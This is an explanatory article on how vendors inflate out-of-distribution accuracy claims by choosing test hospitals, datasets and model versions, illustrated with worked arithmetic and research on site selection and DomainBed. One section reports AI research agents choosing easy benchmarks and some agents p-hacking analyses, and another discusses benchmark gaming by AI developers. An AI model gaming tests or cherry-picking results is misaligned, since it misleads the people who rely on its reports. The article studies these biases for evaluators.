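# Trusting a vendor's out-of-distribution results when the vendor chose the tests

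## What does a vendor claim when it reports out-of-distribution performance?

A machine-learning program for finding tumours in tissue images learns from thousands of examples that pathologists have labelled, and its developer then tests it on other images from the same source. That test is a poor guide to how the program will perform in a hospital with different scanners and patients. Vendors therefore also publish out-of-distribution results, which come from settings unlike those that supplied the training data. They usually choose these settings themselves, and they offer the results to buyers and regulators as evidence that the product will work elsewhere.

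### Environments, familiar and new

An environment, also called a "domain" in machine-learning papers, is a setting that produces data in its own way, such as one hospital, one city or one type of camera. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying differences between environments, gives each environment its own probability distribution over inputs and correct answers. The training data are then a mixture of environments in certain proportions, and the data the system receives later are a different mixture. Data are in-distribution if they follow the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from an environment whose data differ statistically from the training data.

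*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a version of the WILDS tumour-detection task in which the model trains on 302,436 small patches of tissue from 30 slides, ten from each of three hospitals. The in-distribution test uses 33,560 other patches from the same 30 slides. The out-of-distribution test uses 85,054 patches from a fourth hospital, and only this test is evidence of how the model will perform at a new hospital.

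Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and record-keeping, and a model can learn to rely on any of these. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays. Its AUC (the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 being chance) was 0.78 on a random test split. When researchers matched fracture and non-fracture cases on patient traits and on hospital details such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order, the AUC fell to 0.52. The model had apparently learned which scanners and orders were associated with fractures, and those associations may not hold at another hospital.

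Domain generalisation is the branch of machine learning that studies this problem. Researchers train a model on several environments and test it on one it was not trained on. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that, because the model gets no data from the test environment, every method has to assume that some regularity in the training environments carries over. The paper's experiments hide each environment of a dataset in turn and train on the rest. On a standard set of pictures in four styles, ordinary training reached 97.8% accuracy when photographs were the hidden style and 78.0% when cartoons were, and either figure could honestly be reported as an out-of-distribution result.

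The field's stated goals also differ in scope. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) defines the aim as low error on an unseen test environment, while *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines it as good performance in all possible environments. A vendor can easily demonstrate low error on one unseen environment and leave its customers believing the model does well in all of them.

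### Twenty hospitals, five results

In an invented example, twenty hospitals use a vendor's diagnostic model equally often, and none of them supplied training data. The model's true accuracy in a hospital is the share of diagnoses it would get right over an unlimited run of that hospital's patients. This accuracy averages 80% across the 20 hospitals, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Calculations that depend on the shape of this spread use a normal distribution (a bell curve), in which about two-thirds of hospitals lie between 74% and 86%, the weakest of the 20 is typically near 69%, and the strongest is typically near 91%. The vendor reports results from five of the hospitals. The regulator does not know any of the true figures.

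Five test sites is a realistic number. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 691 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For 81.6% of the devices, the summary did not give the number of test sites. Among the rest, the median was four.

A spread of 6 points is also plausible, though the evidence is looser. *A multimodal large language model for evidence-based autism spectrum disorder screening* (2026) reports accuracies from 78.3% to 89.9% in six held-out test groups, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Each group combined several sites, which probably averaged out some of the differences between sites. Van Calster and colleagues cite a COVID-19 mortality model, validated in 24 cohorts, whose AUC in a new cohort was expected to fall between 0.63 and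 0.87. That range corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.06, though AUC and accuracy are on different scales.

### The reported average and the one that matters

Call the environments whose results the vendor publishes or files the reported set. If r₁ to r₅ are the accuracies that the vendor measured in its five hospitals, the reported figure is

R = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅) / 5

The regulator cares about the deployment mix, meaning the environments in which customers use the product, each weighted by its share of use. With a₁ to a₂₀ for the true accuracies and w₁ to w₂₀ for the shares, that quantity is

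D = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₂₀a₂₀

In the example, every share is 1/20 and D is 80%. D is the natural figure to compare with an average, though a regulator may well want to know about the weakest hospital too.

Taken literally, the vendor has claimed only R. The claim that sells the product is that D is about as high, and nobody can state that claim until someone specifies the deployment mix. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the specification of the domain as part of the claim. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) goes further and calls it meaningless to describe a model as "validated" without naming a population and setting. Its example is a tool for diagnosing heart attacks that researchers developed in one Manchester hospital and tested in others nearby. Those tests are good evidence of how the tool performs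 in Manchester but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in London.

An accuracy claim can mislead buyers if the vendor doesn't specify the setting it applies to. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged in 2025 that Workado had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate when independent testing on general-purpose text found 53%. According to the agency, the developers had trained or tuned the underlying model only for academic writing.

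### Four parts of the gap

The difference R − D has four parts.

The vendor tests a finite number of patients in each environment, so each result includes some chance error. If the model's true accuracy at a hospital is 80%, the vendor may measure 77% or 83% in a sample of patients there.

Environment selection is any process, deliberate or not, that makes the reported set easier than the deployment mix.

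Model selection matters because developers usually train many versions of a model, with different settings, stopping points and random starting values, and ship one. If they choose it by looking at results from the five reported hospitals, it will tend to suit those five better than the other fifteen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz complain that some researchers don't report how they chose their settings, so they may have used the test data.

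Change after testing includes anything that happens between a product's test and its use. Sperrin and colleagues note that this interval always exists, since nobody can validate a model on patients who have not yet arrived. During it, the patients or treatments may change. Van Calster and colleagues cite EuroSCORE, a formula for the risk of death after heart surgery. Over eleven years in Britain and Ireland, the mortality it predicted rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The product can also change. In *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026) measured lower sensitivity for a blood-clot detector than its vendor had filed, but they could not establish that their hospitals were running the version the vendor had tested.

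The four parts add up exactly if we compare the version the vendor shipped with a "blind" version, the one it would have shipped if it had seen no results from the five hospitals. Suppose the vendor reports 87%, which makes the gap in the example 7 points. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Part of the gap | How to compute it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Chance error | Reported figure (87%) minus the shipped version's true average in the five hospitals (86%) | 1 |
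| Environment selection | Blind version's true average in the five hospitals (83%) minus its true average in all 20 (79%) | 4 |
| Model selection | Shipped version's lead in the five hospitals over all 20 (86% − 81% = 5 points) minus the blind version's lead (4 points) | 1 |
| Change after testing | Shipped version's true average in all 20 at the time of the test (81%) minus its average in use (80%) | 1 |

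In this example, the shipped version is better than the blind one by 2 points across all 20 hospitals. Choosing the model on the test results improved the product, but it also inflated the 87% score, which is the only one the regulator sees. The real improvement is one reason developers do this without any sense of wrongdoing.

### Why more patients do not close the gap

A vendor whose figure is questioned may offer to test more patients in the same five hospitals. This reduces only chance error. With 100 patients per hospital, chance error has a standard deviation of about 4 points in each hospital and 1.8 points in the average of the five. With 10,000 patients per hospital, the standard deviation of the average falls to about 0.2 points. The extra patients give a more precise estimate of the model's accuracy in those five hospitals but add no information about the other fifteen.

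This holds even if nobody has tilted the choice. Suppose a lottery picks the five hospitals. Their true average will still miss the average of all 20, in one direction or the other, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Put together with chance error, the reported figure is off by about 3.0 points in the small test and 2.4 in the large one, so that a hundredfold increase in patients removes a fifth of the uncertainty. A vendor that prints a margin of error based only on the number of patients will show a very narrow band, and the band will be around the wrong quantity. (Larger tests do have one further benefit. A developer who picks the best-scoring of many versions tends to pick a lucky one, and there is less luck to pick from in a large test. The ledger counts that luck as chance error.)

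*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) shows how the choice of test sites can bias results, using a programme by the company Opower that mails households a comparison of their energy use with their neighbours'. Electricity utilities had tested the programme in 111 randomised trials, the first ten of which covered 508,000 households. Chance error was therefore small, and Allcott could adjust for differences between the households at different sites. Predictions from those ten trials still overstated the average saving in the next 101 by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, a large error for a programme that press reports, relying on early results, credited with savings of around 2%. We would have to calculate how far selection could shift the average in the hospital example, but Allcott's trials show that testing many people does not prevent this bias.

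### Fraud, choice and accident

A reported set can end up easier than the deployment mix in three quite different ways.

The vendor may commit fraud by inventing results, altering them, or lying about how it chose them. For instance, it might test at twelve hospitals and present the five with the best results as the only ones it tried.

A vendor may also select hospitals deliberately and still report only correct numbers. It might test twelve hospitals and publish the best five results, naming those hospitals and claiming nothing about any others. Or it might never test the difficult hospitals, because it can guess from their old scanners that the results would be poor.

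The line between these two is not sharp. In the US rules for federally funded health research, the section *Falsification* (2024) of the Code of Federal Regulations covers both changing data and omitting results "such that the research is not accurately represented in the research record". Those rules bind researchers, not vendors as such, but by that standard it would be hard to defend a vendor that published the best five of twelve results under the heading "performance across hospitals". The heading "performance in these five hospitals" would be easier to defend for the same five results.

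Unintended selection is probably the hardest kind to see from outside. The same code, under *Research misconduct* (2024), excludes honest error, and much of this selection is not even error. Allcott found that utilities in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the Opower programme, and that their customers also responded to it more. Many utilities started with their heaviest users, which was a sensible use of a limited budget. Similarly, Allcott found that US hospitals that had hosted clinical trials were larger, more urban and better equipped than those that never had. A vendor that works with whichever hospitals answer its emails and have their records in order will test in hospitals like these.

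Experts who choose test material to suit a task can make the task easier without meaning to. *WorkWorlds* (2026) tested AI agents, which are programs that carry out office work in several steps, on the same eight tasks in two kinds of simulated company. The agents passed 76.7% of the time when experts had selected the company's files for the tasks, compared with 68.0% when the files had existed before anyone thought of the tasks. They did better with the selected files because they found the relevant evidence more often.

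The arithmetic of the gap is the same in all three cases, and a regulator cannot tell them apart from five numbers. The vendor's intent still affects what the regulator can do. The threat of punishment may deter a vendor from lying, but it does little about one that sincerely believes its five hospitals are typical.

### What the regulator has to go on

Suppose a regulator has the vendor's report but had no say in which tests the vendor ran, which is a weak but common position. It may also have some records of the testing, such as a plan written beforehand or a list of the hospitals the vendor approached, and it may later receive data from hospitals that use the product.

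This is close to current practice for medical devices in the United States. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe how manufacturers typically present their own validation studies to the FDA and, once they have authorisation, often write the summary that the agency publishes. They used a language model to read the summaries of more than 1,200 AI devices and found that the share mentioning tests at more than one site had risen from 20% to over 50%. Testing at more sites gives a regulator more evidence, but a summary can mention several sites without explaining how the manufacturer chose them.

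## How much can the choice of test environments inflate the result?

A vendor can substantially inflate its reported accuracy using only true results. In the hospital example, a vendor that publishes its best five results out of 20 can expect to report about 87.3% accuracy for a model that is right 80% of the time. The inflation depends mostly on how much the hospitals differ and how well the vendor can tell the easy ones from the hard ones.

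### The best five of twenty

Suppose that the vendor has tested in all 20 hospitals, with so many patients that chance error is negligible, and publishes the five highest results. If we draw 20 values from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and sort them, the highest will be 1.87 on average and the next four will be 1.41, 1.13, 0.92 and 0.75. The mean of these five is 1.21. Accuracy has a standard deviation of 6 points across hospitals, so the expected figure is

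R = 80 + 6 × 1.21 = 87.3%

The same method works for any number of hospitals.

| Results the vendor publishes | Expected average | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1 of 20 | 91.2% | 11.2 |
| Best 3 | 88.8% | 8.8 |
| Best 5 | 87.3% | 7.3 |
| Best 10 | 84.6% | 4.6 |
| Best 15 | 82.4% | 2.4 |
| All 20 | 80.0% | 0 |

Even a vendor that drops only its five worst hospitals gains 2.4 points. One that tests in only 12 randomly chosen hospitals and publishes its best five results can expect to report 85.3%.

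Inflation is proportional to how much the model's performance varies between hospitals. With a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 6, the best five hospitals would average 83.6%. If the model worked equally well everywhere, the choice of hospitals would make no difference. A vendor therefore gains most from choosing the hospitals when its model generalizes poorly.

Selection also makes the model look more consistent than it is. The five published results would typically be close to 91%, 88%, 87%, 86% and 84%, a range of about 7 points, while all 20 would typically range from 69% to 91%. A buyer may reasonably take five good results so close together as further evidence that the model is reliable.

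The calculation above assumes that accuracy follows a bell curve, and other distributions give different answers. Suppose that 18 hospitals have an accuracy of 82% and two have 62%. The mean is still 80% and the standard deviation is still 6 points, but the best five now average 82%, so selection adds only 2 points. It also hides two hospitals where the model is wrong more than a third of the time, which may be the more serious omission. If instead five hospitals have an accuracy of 90.4% and the other 15 have about 76.5%, the mean and standard deviation are again the same, but selection adds 10.4 points. This is the most that choosing the best five of 20 hospitals can add with this mean and standard deviation.

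### What a retest would find

Real tests are finite. With 200 patients per hospital, chance error has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and the measured results spread out more than the true accuracies do:

√(6² + 2.8²) ≈ 6.6 points

The best five measured results therefore average 80 + 6.6 × 1.21, or about 88.1%. Some of these hospitals are in the top five because the model does well there, and others because they had a lucky sample. The real share of the excess over 80% is the true variance divided by the total variance, 36/44, or 82%. True accuracy in the chosen five averages about 80 + 0.82 × 8.1 = 86.6%.

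A regulator that distrusted the 88.1% might repeat the test in the same five hospitals with new patients. It would find about 86.6%, and the vendor could fairly say that an independent test had come within two points of its claim. But the retest would remove only the 1.5 points of inflation due to luck, out of 8.1. The rest comes from selecting easy hospitals, and the retest would use the same ones.

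Larger tests make a retest even less useful for this purpose.

| Patients per hospital | Vendor reports | Retest in the same five finds | Inflation exposed | Inflation left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90.0% | 85.3% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 88.1% | 86.6% | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| 2,000 | 87.4% | 87.2% | 0.2 | 7.2 |

A vendor with 2,000 patients per hospital would pass the retest almost perfectly and still overstate its model's general accuracy by more than 7 points. In the 200-patient case, the model's true average accuracy at the 15 hospitals the vendor left out is 77.8%, about ten points below the published figure.

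### Making a method win

Machine-learning researchers face a similar temptation when they compare a new method with older ones, since they usually choose the datasets. They stand to gain first place in a ranking, and outsiders can often run the experiments on the datasets a paper left out.

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of datasets can improve a method's ranking. They ran 13 methods for predicting the next values in a series, such as monthly tourist numbers or daily traffic, on 13 standard datasets, then looked for small sets of datasets that would put each method at the top. With four datasets, which they describe as typical of published studies, 46% of the methods could be ranked first and 77% could be ranked in the top three. With three datasets, the figures rose to 54% and 92%.

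One of the 13 methods, a type of neural network called TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. Its developers could still have presented it as the best method on as many as six well-chosen datasets.

Using more datasets helps, but only partly. Roque and colleagues found that going from three datasets to six cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%, yet 77% of the methods could still be placed in the top three by choosing which six to use. In the hospital example, going from the best three to the best six reduces the inflation by about a quarter, from 8.8 points to 6.7.

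These percentages show what cherry-picking datasets makes possible. Roque and colleagues count even a random choice of a few unrepresentative datasets as cherry-picking, and they do not estimate how many published claims arose this way.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example. Its authors maintain the archive, a public collection of datasets for classifying time series. They wrote a mock research report about a new method called FQT, which discards the first quarter of every series and applies a standard method to the rest. The report used genuine results from 20 of the archive's datasets. FQT beat the standard method on all 20, cutting the error rate by 2.7 points on average and by 6.8 points at best.

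On the full archive of 85 datasets, FQT cut the error by at least one point on 19 and lost or drew on the other 66. Its losses were larger than its gains, and its accuracy on one set of medical images fell by 23 points. Dau and colleagues point out that a reader who sees only a subset has essentially no way to know whether the researchers chose it before or after they saw the results. For some years the archive had asked users to pledge informally to test on every dataset, but some still published results from only a few.

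It is harder to establish whether researchers commonly exploit this freedom. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* surveyed papers that introduced new methods and found that they often reported the new method as better than existing ones and never as worse. It names the search for a favourable dataset as the first and most obvious cause. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) looked at methods for choosing a model's input variables. New methods won between 33.3% and 100% of their comparisons, and the win rate was generally higher in papers with fewer datasets and fewer competitors. Selective choice would produce this pattern, but so would luck combined with a tendency to publish methods that win, because a method is more likely to win every comparison by chance when there are few of them.

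A small number of test environments is not necessarily a fault. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, looked for a few datasets that would reproduce the ranking of methods on a full collection of 112. They selected datasets by their statistical features, without using any method's performance, and tried rules that favour typical or varied examples. With only five datasets, their best rule produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.95 with the full one. Five hospitals might therefore be enough to give a fair picture if someone chose them for how well they represent the rest, although similar rules did barely better than a random draw in recommender systems (programs that suggest products or films). However, the hospital regulator needs a correct accuracy figure, and a correct ranking of methods does not guarantee one.

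### Selection that nobody intended

The best-of-20 calculation assumes a vendor that has seen every result. Most vendors choose their test hospitals with few results in hand or none, and go by something else, such as whether a hospital has modern scanners. This still inflates the result if the trait is related to accuracy. Let ρ be the correlation between them, which is 1 if the trait predicts accuracy perfectly and 0 if it is no guide at all. If both follow bell curves, a vendor that takes the five hospitals with the highest values of the trait can expect an inflation of

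ρ × 7.3 points

With a correlation of 0.5, which is far from a reliable guide, the inflation is 3.6 points. A vendor could inflate its result that much without ever knowing it, by preferring hospitals with tidy records.

Allcott observed this kind of selection in Opower's energy-saving programme. Two methods used data from the first ten sites to predict average electricity savings of about 1.7% and 1.9% at the 101 later sites, but households there saved 1.26%. The 1.9% prediction was further off because it adjusted for differences between households. More of the later homes had electric heating, and such homes had saved more in the early trials, so the adjustment raised the forecast when it should have lowered it.

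The company's founders approached 50 to 100 utilities to sign up the first ten, starting with people they already knew. The utilities that agreed tended to have richer and more environmentally conscious customers. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until early results were in and state conservation rules had tightened. When they joined, their customers saved less, perhaps because those customers paid less attention to mail from the company.

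Some of the selection was deliberate, such as starting with the heaviest users. When a utility later extended the programme to another group, the new site saved on average 0.09 percentage points less than the one before. But Opower's president, whose account Allcott relies on for the choice between utilities, said that neither the company nor the utilities had much idea at first where the programme would work best.

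Savings had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points across the 111 sites, so even the smaller of the two prediction errors, 0.41 points, was about nine-tenths of a standard deviation. In the hospital example, a shift of the same relative size would be more than 5 points, compared with 7.3 for a vendor that deliberately picks the five best. The comparison is rough because it applies a result about energy savings to diagnostic accuracy, but it suggests that ordinary business decisions can produce most of the inflation that deliberate selection could.

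A description of each test site may not be enough for a regulator to correct for this. Allcott had good data on the utilities' customers, size, ownership and other energy programmes, but these explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites. Adding more sites in the order they joined did not help much either. Allcott forecast the 111-site average from the earliest sites and from the same number of sites drawn at random. The random draws gave clearly better forecasts until only the last 10 to 30 sites were left to add.

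The choice of test sites can also understate a result. Allcott notes that an organisation keen to try new programmes may already run several good ones, which leaves less for a new one to improve. The well-equipped US hospitals that host clinical trials also record more complications than others, possibly because they treat sicker patients. A diagnostic model tested only in those hospitals might look worse than it would in ordinary ones. A regulator that knows only that the vendor chose the sites should suspect that the result is inflated, but cannot rule out that it is understated.

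### Machines that choose their own tests

AI systems now carry out research, including the choice of tests, and experimenters can repeat that choice many times to see what drives it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, did this with two systems that design experiments and write papers on their own. They invented a task in which a program must work out a hidden rule from strings of coloured shapes, so that the systems could not rely on anything they had read. They then built 20 benchmarks (standard tests) for the task, ranging from easy to very hard, gave them meaningless names and shuffled their order for every run. Each system had to choose four benchmarks and could see the best earlier score on each, which was higher for the easier ones.

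The AI Scientist v2 took 47.1% of its choices from the easiest fifth of the benchmarks. When the experimenters removed others' earlier scores, the share fell to 18.0%, close to the 20% expected from random choice. The system had favoured tests on which others had done well, and this was enough to make the set easier. It chose the tests before running any experiment, so it could not have been picking those on which its own method had done well.

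The other system, Agent Laboratory, did not choose benchmarks by difficulty. In 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four on the list. This was harmless in the experiment because the list was shuffled. But in a company, if whoever writes the list puts the most familiar or convenient sites first, a system like this will choose those sites.

Both systems date from 2025, and newer ones behave less predictably. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) studied p-hacking, the practice of trying one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. Leading AI agents refused to p-hack in one setting and did it in up to 100% of their analyses in another. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found better conduct in two case studies. Researchers read the agents' logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agents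 had given up attractive claims in favour of negative results. Seven of eleven people had predicted that the agents would p-hack or cherry-pick. Two cases cannot establish how often agents behave well. A vendor that hands its testing to an agent should not assume that this removes human bias from the choice of tests, or that it introduces a new bias.

### A search for gaming that found little

Some evidence points the other way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, checked whether AI models score suspiciously well on the benchmarks that their developers like to report. They began with a formula that places models and benchmarks on a single scale:

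score = S(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. S is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0% and 100% and gives 50% when capability equals difficulty.

Ho and colleagues then divided recent benchmarks into nine on which at least one of eight large AI developers had publicly reported a score and ten on which none had. They estimated every model's capability twice, once from each group, always including one benchmark in both groups to put the two estimates on a common scale.

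Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two to three months of progress at the paper's estimate of 0.55 units a year. To see whether luck could explain the gap, the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks at random and measured the difference between the halves. Random splits gave a gap at least as large between 10% and 37% of the time, depending on which benchmark they used as the link. They found no statistically significant evidence that developers were optimising for benchmarks or reporting them strategically.

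This result is evidence against the suspicion that public AI scores mostly don't reflect real ability, but the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the gaps from random splits roughly follow a bell curve, the observed gap would have needed to be 1.5 to 2 times as large, or four to six months of progress, to count as significant.

The method also could not detect inflation that raised every model's score equally. Suppose every developer trained hard for a certain benchmark and every model gained the same amount on it. In the formula, adding a fixed amount to every C has the same effect on the scores as subtracting it from D, so the benchmark would appear easy.

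The grouping can also hide the advantage a vendor gets from choosing its own tests, because a benchmark counted as "reported" if any one of the eight developers had published a score on it. For example, if one developer reports only coding tests because its models are good at coding, and another reports only image tests for the same reason, both kinds of test go into the "reported" group. Each developer's strength then offsets the other's weakness, so the average shows little advantage even though each developer's choice made its own models look better.

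This could happen, since Ho and colleagues also found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. They also left out systems that developers had tuned heavily for a single benchmark. This was sensible for measuring general capability, but it removed some of the systems most likely to have inflated results. A sharper test would compare how each developer's models did on the benchmarks it reported with how they did on those it left out.

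Even that comparison would need care, since developers leave out benchmarks for different reasons. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers of leading models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, no longer report scores on MMLU and MATH-500, two older tests on which their models would have scored very well because the best models now get near-perfect scores. The paper adds that developers may also omit a result because of cost or commercial strategy, and readers can't tell the reason from a blank in a table.

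Developers gain little by reporting an easy public benchmark, because everyone knows it is easy. Rivals have published their own scores on it, and outsiders can often run the tests that a developer skipped. The hospital vendor is much less constrained, because its buyers cannot tell an easy hospital from a hard one by name and no competitor has published results from the same five. The patient records needed to check whether those five were easier are in 15 hospitals that the vendor never mentioned.

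## How can choosing the model inflate the result?

A vendor can also raise its score without changing the list of test hospitals, by using their results to choose which version of its model to ship. This adds little more than a point on most of the image datasets that researchers use, but it can add far more when the training data would lead the vendor to choose the wrong version.

### Twenty versions, five hospitals

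Suppose a lottery picks the five test hospitals, which rules out environment selection, and the vendor tests 20 versions of its model there on so many patients that chance error is negligible. Every version is right 80% of the time across all 20 hospitals, but each has its own strengths. In any one hospital, the versions' accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points. Over five hospitals these strengths and weaknesses partly cancel, and the standard deviation falls to about 1.2 points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a vendor that reports its best version can expect to gain

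1.87 × 1.2 = 2.2 points

This gain is less than a third of the 7.3 points the vendor could add by publishing results from only the best five of 20 hospitals. Retesting with new patients would not remove it, because the winning version really is better in those five hospitals. In the other 15, that version scores about 0.7 points below 80%.

The example assumes that no version is better than another overall. If some are, part of the gain is a real improvement.

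### Three ways to choose

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method for coping with new environments is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose among the model versions it produces. They built DomainBed, a software testbed with three selection methods, to compare ways of making that choice. Suppose a developer has training data from four hospitals and wants to know how the model will do in a fifth.

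With training-domain validation, the developer sets aside 20% of the data from each of the four training hospitals and trains every version of the model on the rest. It then picks the version with the highest accuracy on the pooled set-aside data, without using any data from the fifth hospital. This works if the fifth hospital's data resemble the training data, but whether they do is in doubt.

Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the move to a new hospital. For each candidate group of settings, the developer trains four models, leaving a different one of the four hospitals out of each, and scores each model on its left-out hospital. The developer then picks the settings with the best average score and retrains on all four hospitals. This assumes that the old hospitals and the new one come from the same wider pool, and that the developer wants a good average over that pool.

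Oracle selection uses data from the fifth hospital itself. The developer scores every version on a sample of that hospital's patients, picks the best, and reports its accuracy on the hospital's other patients. This requires labelled data from the test environment, which a developer facing a truly new hospital would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to run a benchmark, and they ask researchers to label such results clearly. They also limited access to the test environment, since a developer with unlimited access could train on it. They allowed only 20 scores per method, one for each version, and did not let those scores determine when to stop training. Another safeguard they mention is adding random noise to each score before the developer sees it.

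### What DomainBed found

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine training methods on seven image datasets. One was empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ordinary training that minimises the average error over all the training data. The other eight were designed to cope with new environments. For every method and test environment, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times. They trained 45,900 neural networks in total, more than half of them for leave-one-domain-out, which needs extra networks for the environments it holds out.

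The table gives accuracies from the July 2020 first version of the study. It includes invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method meant to make a model rely only on patterns that work equally well in every training environment.

| Method and data | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, all seven datasets | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| ERM, without Colored MNIST | 69.5% | 68.7% | 70.7% |
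| IRM, all seven datasets | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| IRM, Colored MNIST | 51.8% | 36.3% | 70.2% |
| IRM, DomainNet | 35.7% | 35.3% | 36.0% |

Under any one selection method, none of the eight specialised methods beat ERM by more than a point. The choice of selection method therefore mattered more than the choice of training method. When both used training-domain validation, IRM was a point worse than ERM. But a researcher who used the oracle for IRM and training-domain validation for ERM could report that IRM was 2.2 points better. A vendor comparing its new product with a competitor's older one can create the same false advantage by tuning only its own product on the test hospitals.

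### Why Colored MNIST jumps

Colored MNIST is an artificial dataset of handwritten digits, each coloured red or blue, which the model has to sort into two classes. The digit's shape indicates the right class 75% of the time in all three environments, while its colour matches the class in 10% of pictures in the first environment, 20% in the second and 90% in the third. The link between colour and class is therefore a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in some environments and fails in others.

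Suppose the 90% environment is the hidden one. In the two training environments, colour matches the class about 15% of the time, so a model that always predicts the class that doesn't match the colour is right about 85% of the time. Using shape is right only 75% of the time, so ordinary training learns the colour rule. In the hidden environment, that rule is right only 10% of the time.

Suppose that one of the 20 groups of settings produces a model that relies on shape. It would score about 75% everywhere, including on the validation data from the training environments, where the colour models score 85%. A developer using training-domain validation would therefore reject the only good model. A developer who looks at the hidden environment would choose it, because it scores 75% there and the colour models score 10%.

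This is roughly what happened in DomainBed. With the 90% environment hidden, IRM scored 10.1% under training-domain validation and 65.2% under the oracle, while ERM rose from 10.0% to 30.0%. When either of the other environments was hidden, IRM's score changed by less than a point, because colour was then linked to the label in opposite directions in the two training environments, and predicting from it was little better than chance. The whole increase in IRM's average, from 51.8% to 70.2%, therefore comes from the 90% environment.

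Leave-one-domain-out did even worse than training-domain validation here. With two training environments, holding one out leaves only one to train on, so the training data doesn't show that the link between colour and class varies. When colour indicates opposite classes in the two environments, a model that learns to use colour in one fails on the other. The method probably favoured settings under which the model learned almost nothing, since IRM scored about 49% in both of the environments where it had otherwise done well.

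Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *WOODS*, set up the same problem with wave signals instead of pictures. In training, a low-frequency part of the signal predicted the label 85% of the time and a high-frequency part 75% of the time. At test, the low-frequency link reversed, and ERM scored 9.8%.

Most natural datasets contain no such reversal. DomainNet has 586,575 pictures in six styles, such as clip art and sketches, and the oracle raised ERM's score there by 0.4 points and IRM's by 0.3. Settings that work well on five styles evidently tend to work well on the sixth. TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations, is an exception. The oracle raised ERM's score there from 47.2% to 52.7%, so natural datasets can also show a large effect. Hospital data can contain misleading cues too, such as the scanners and urgent orders that the hip-fracture model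 had apparently learned to recognise.

### Practice since 2020

Six years later, researchers still do not agree on how to choose the model. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) follows DomainBed and uses training-domain validation. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, mainly uses the same method but also reports oracle results, with a warning that they leak test information. *PEER pressure* (2025) tuned its settings on the test data, following earlier papers, but also reports a check using validation data from elsewhere.

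*Moment Alignment* (2025) puts its oracle results in the main text and the others in an appendix. It argues that oracle selection is the more realistic test because few practitioners would use a model without trying it on at least a little data from the new setting. This is a fair point about some products. If a vendor tunes its model in every hospital before switching it on, a score from tuned hospitals describes what customers will get. But if the vendor tunes the model only in the five hospitals it reports, the score doesn't describe what the other 15 will get.

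A developer would have less reason to look at test data if another rule reliably found the best version. Zaveri (2026) searched for such a rule in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, measuring how 64 groups of settings performed in every test environment of two image datasets. On average, the settings picked by training-domain validation scored 0.94 points below the best of the 64, and those picked by a leave-one-domain-out average scored 2.06 points below it. These figures probably overstate the shortfall a little, because the best of 64 measured scores is partly due to luck.

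Zaveri then used those results to design a new rule. It keeps the 16 groups of settings that do best under training-domain validation, then picks the one with the highest and steadiest leave-one-domain-out scores. Zaveri fixed the rule before using two further datasets, which had 14 test environments between them. The new rule did better than training-domain validation in five environments and worse in nine. With the two datasets weighted equally, it scored 0.10 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to +0.96, which is consistent with a modest gain or a modest loss. In all 14 environments, the rule had picked settings that looked more robust on the training data.

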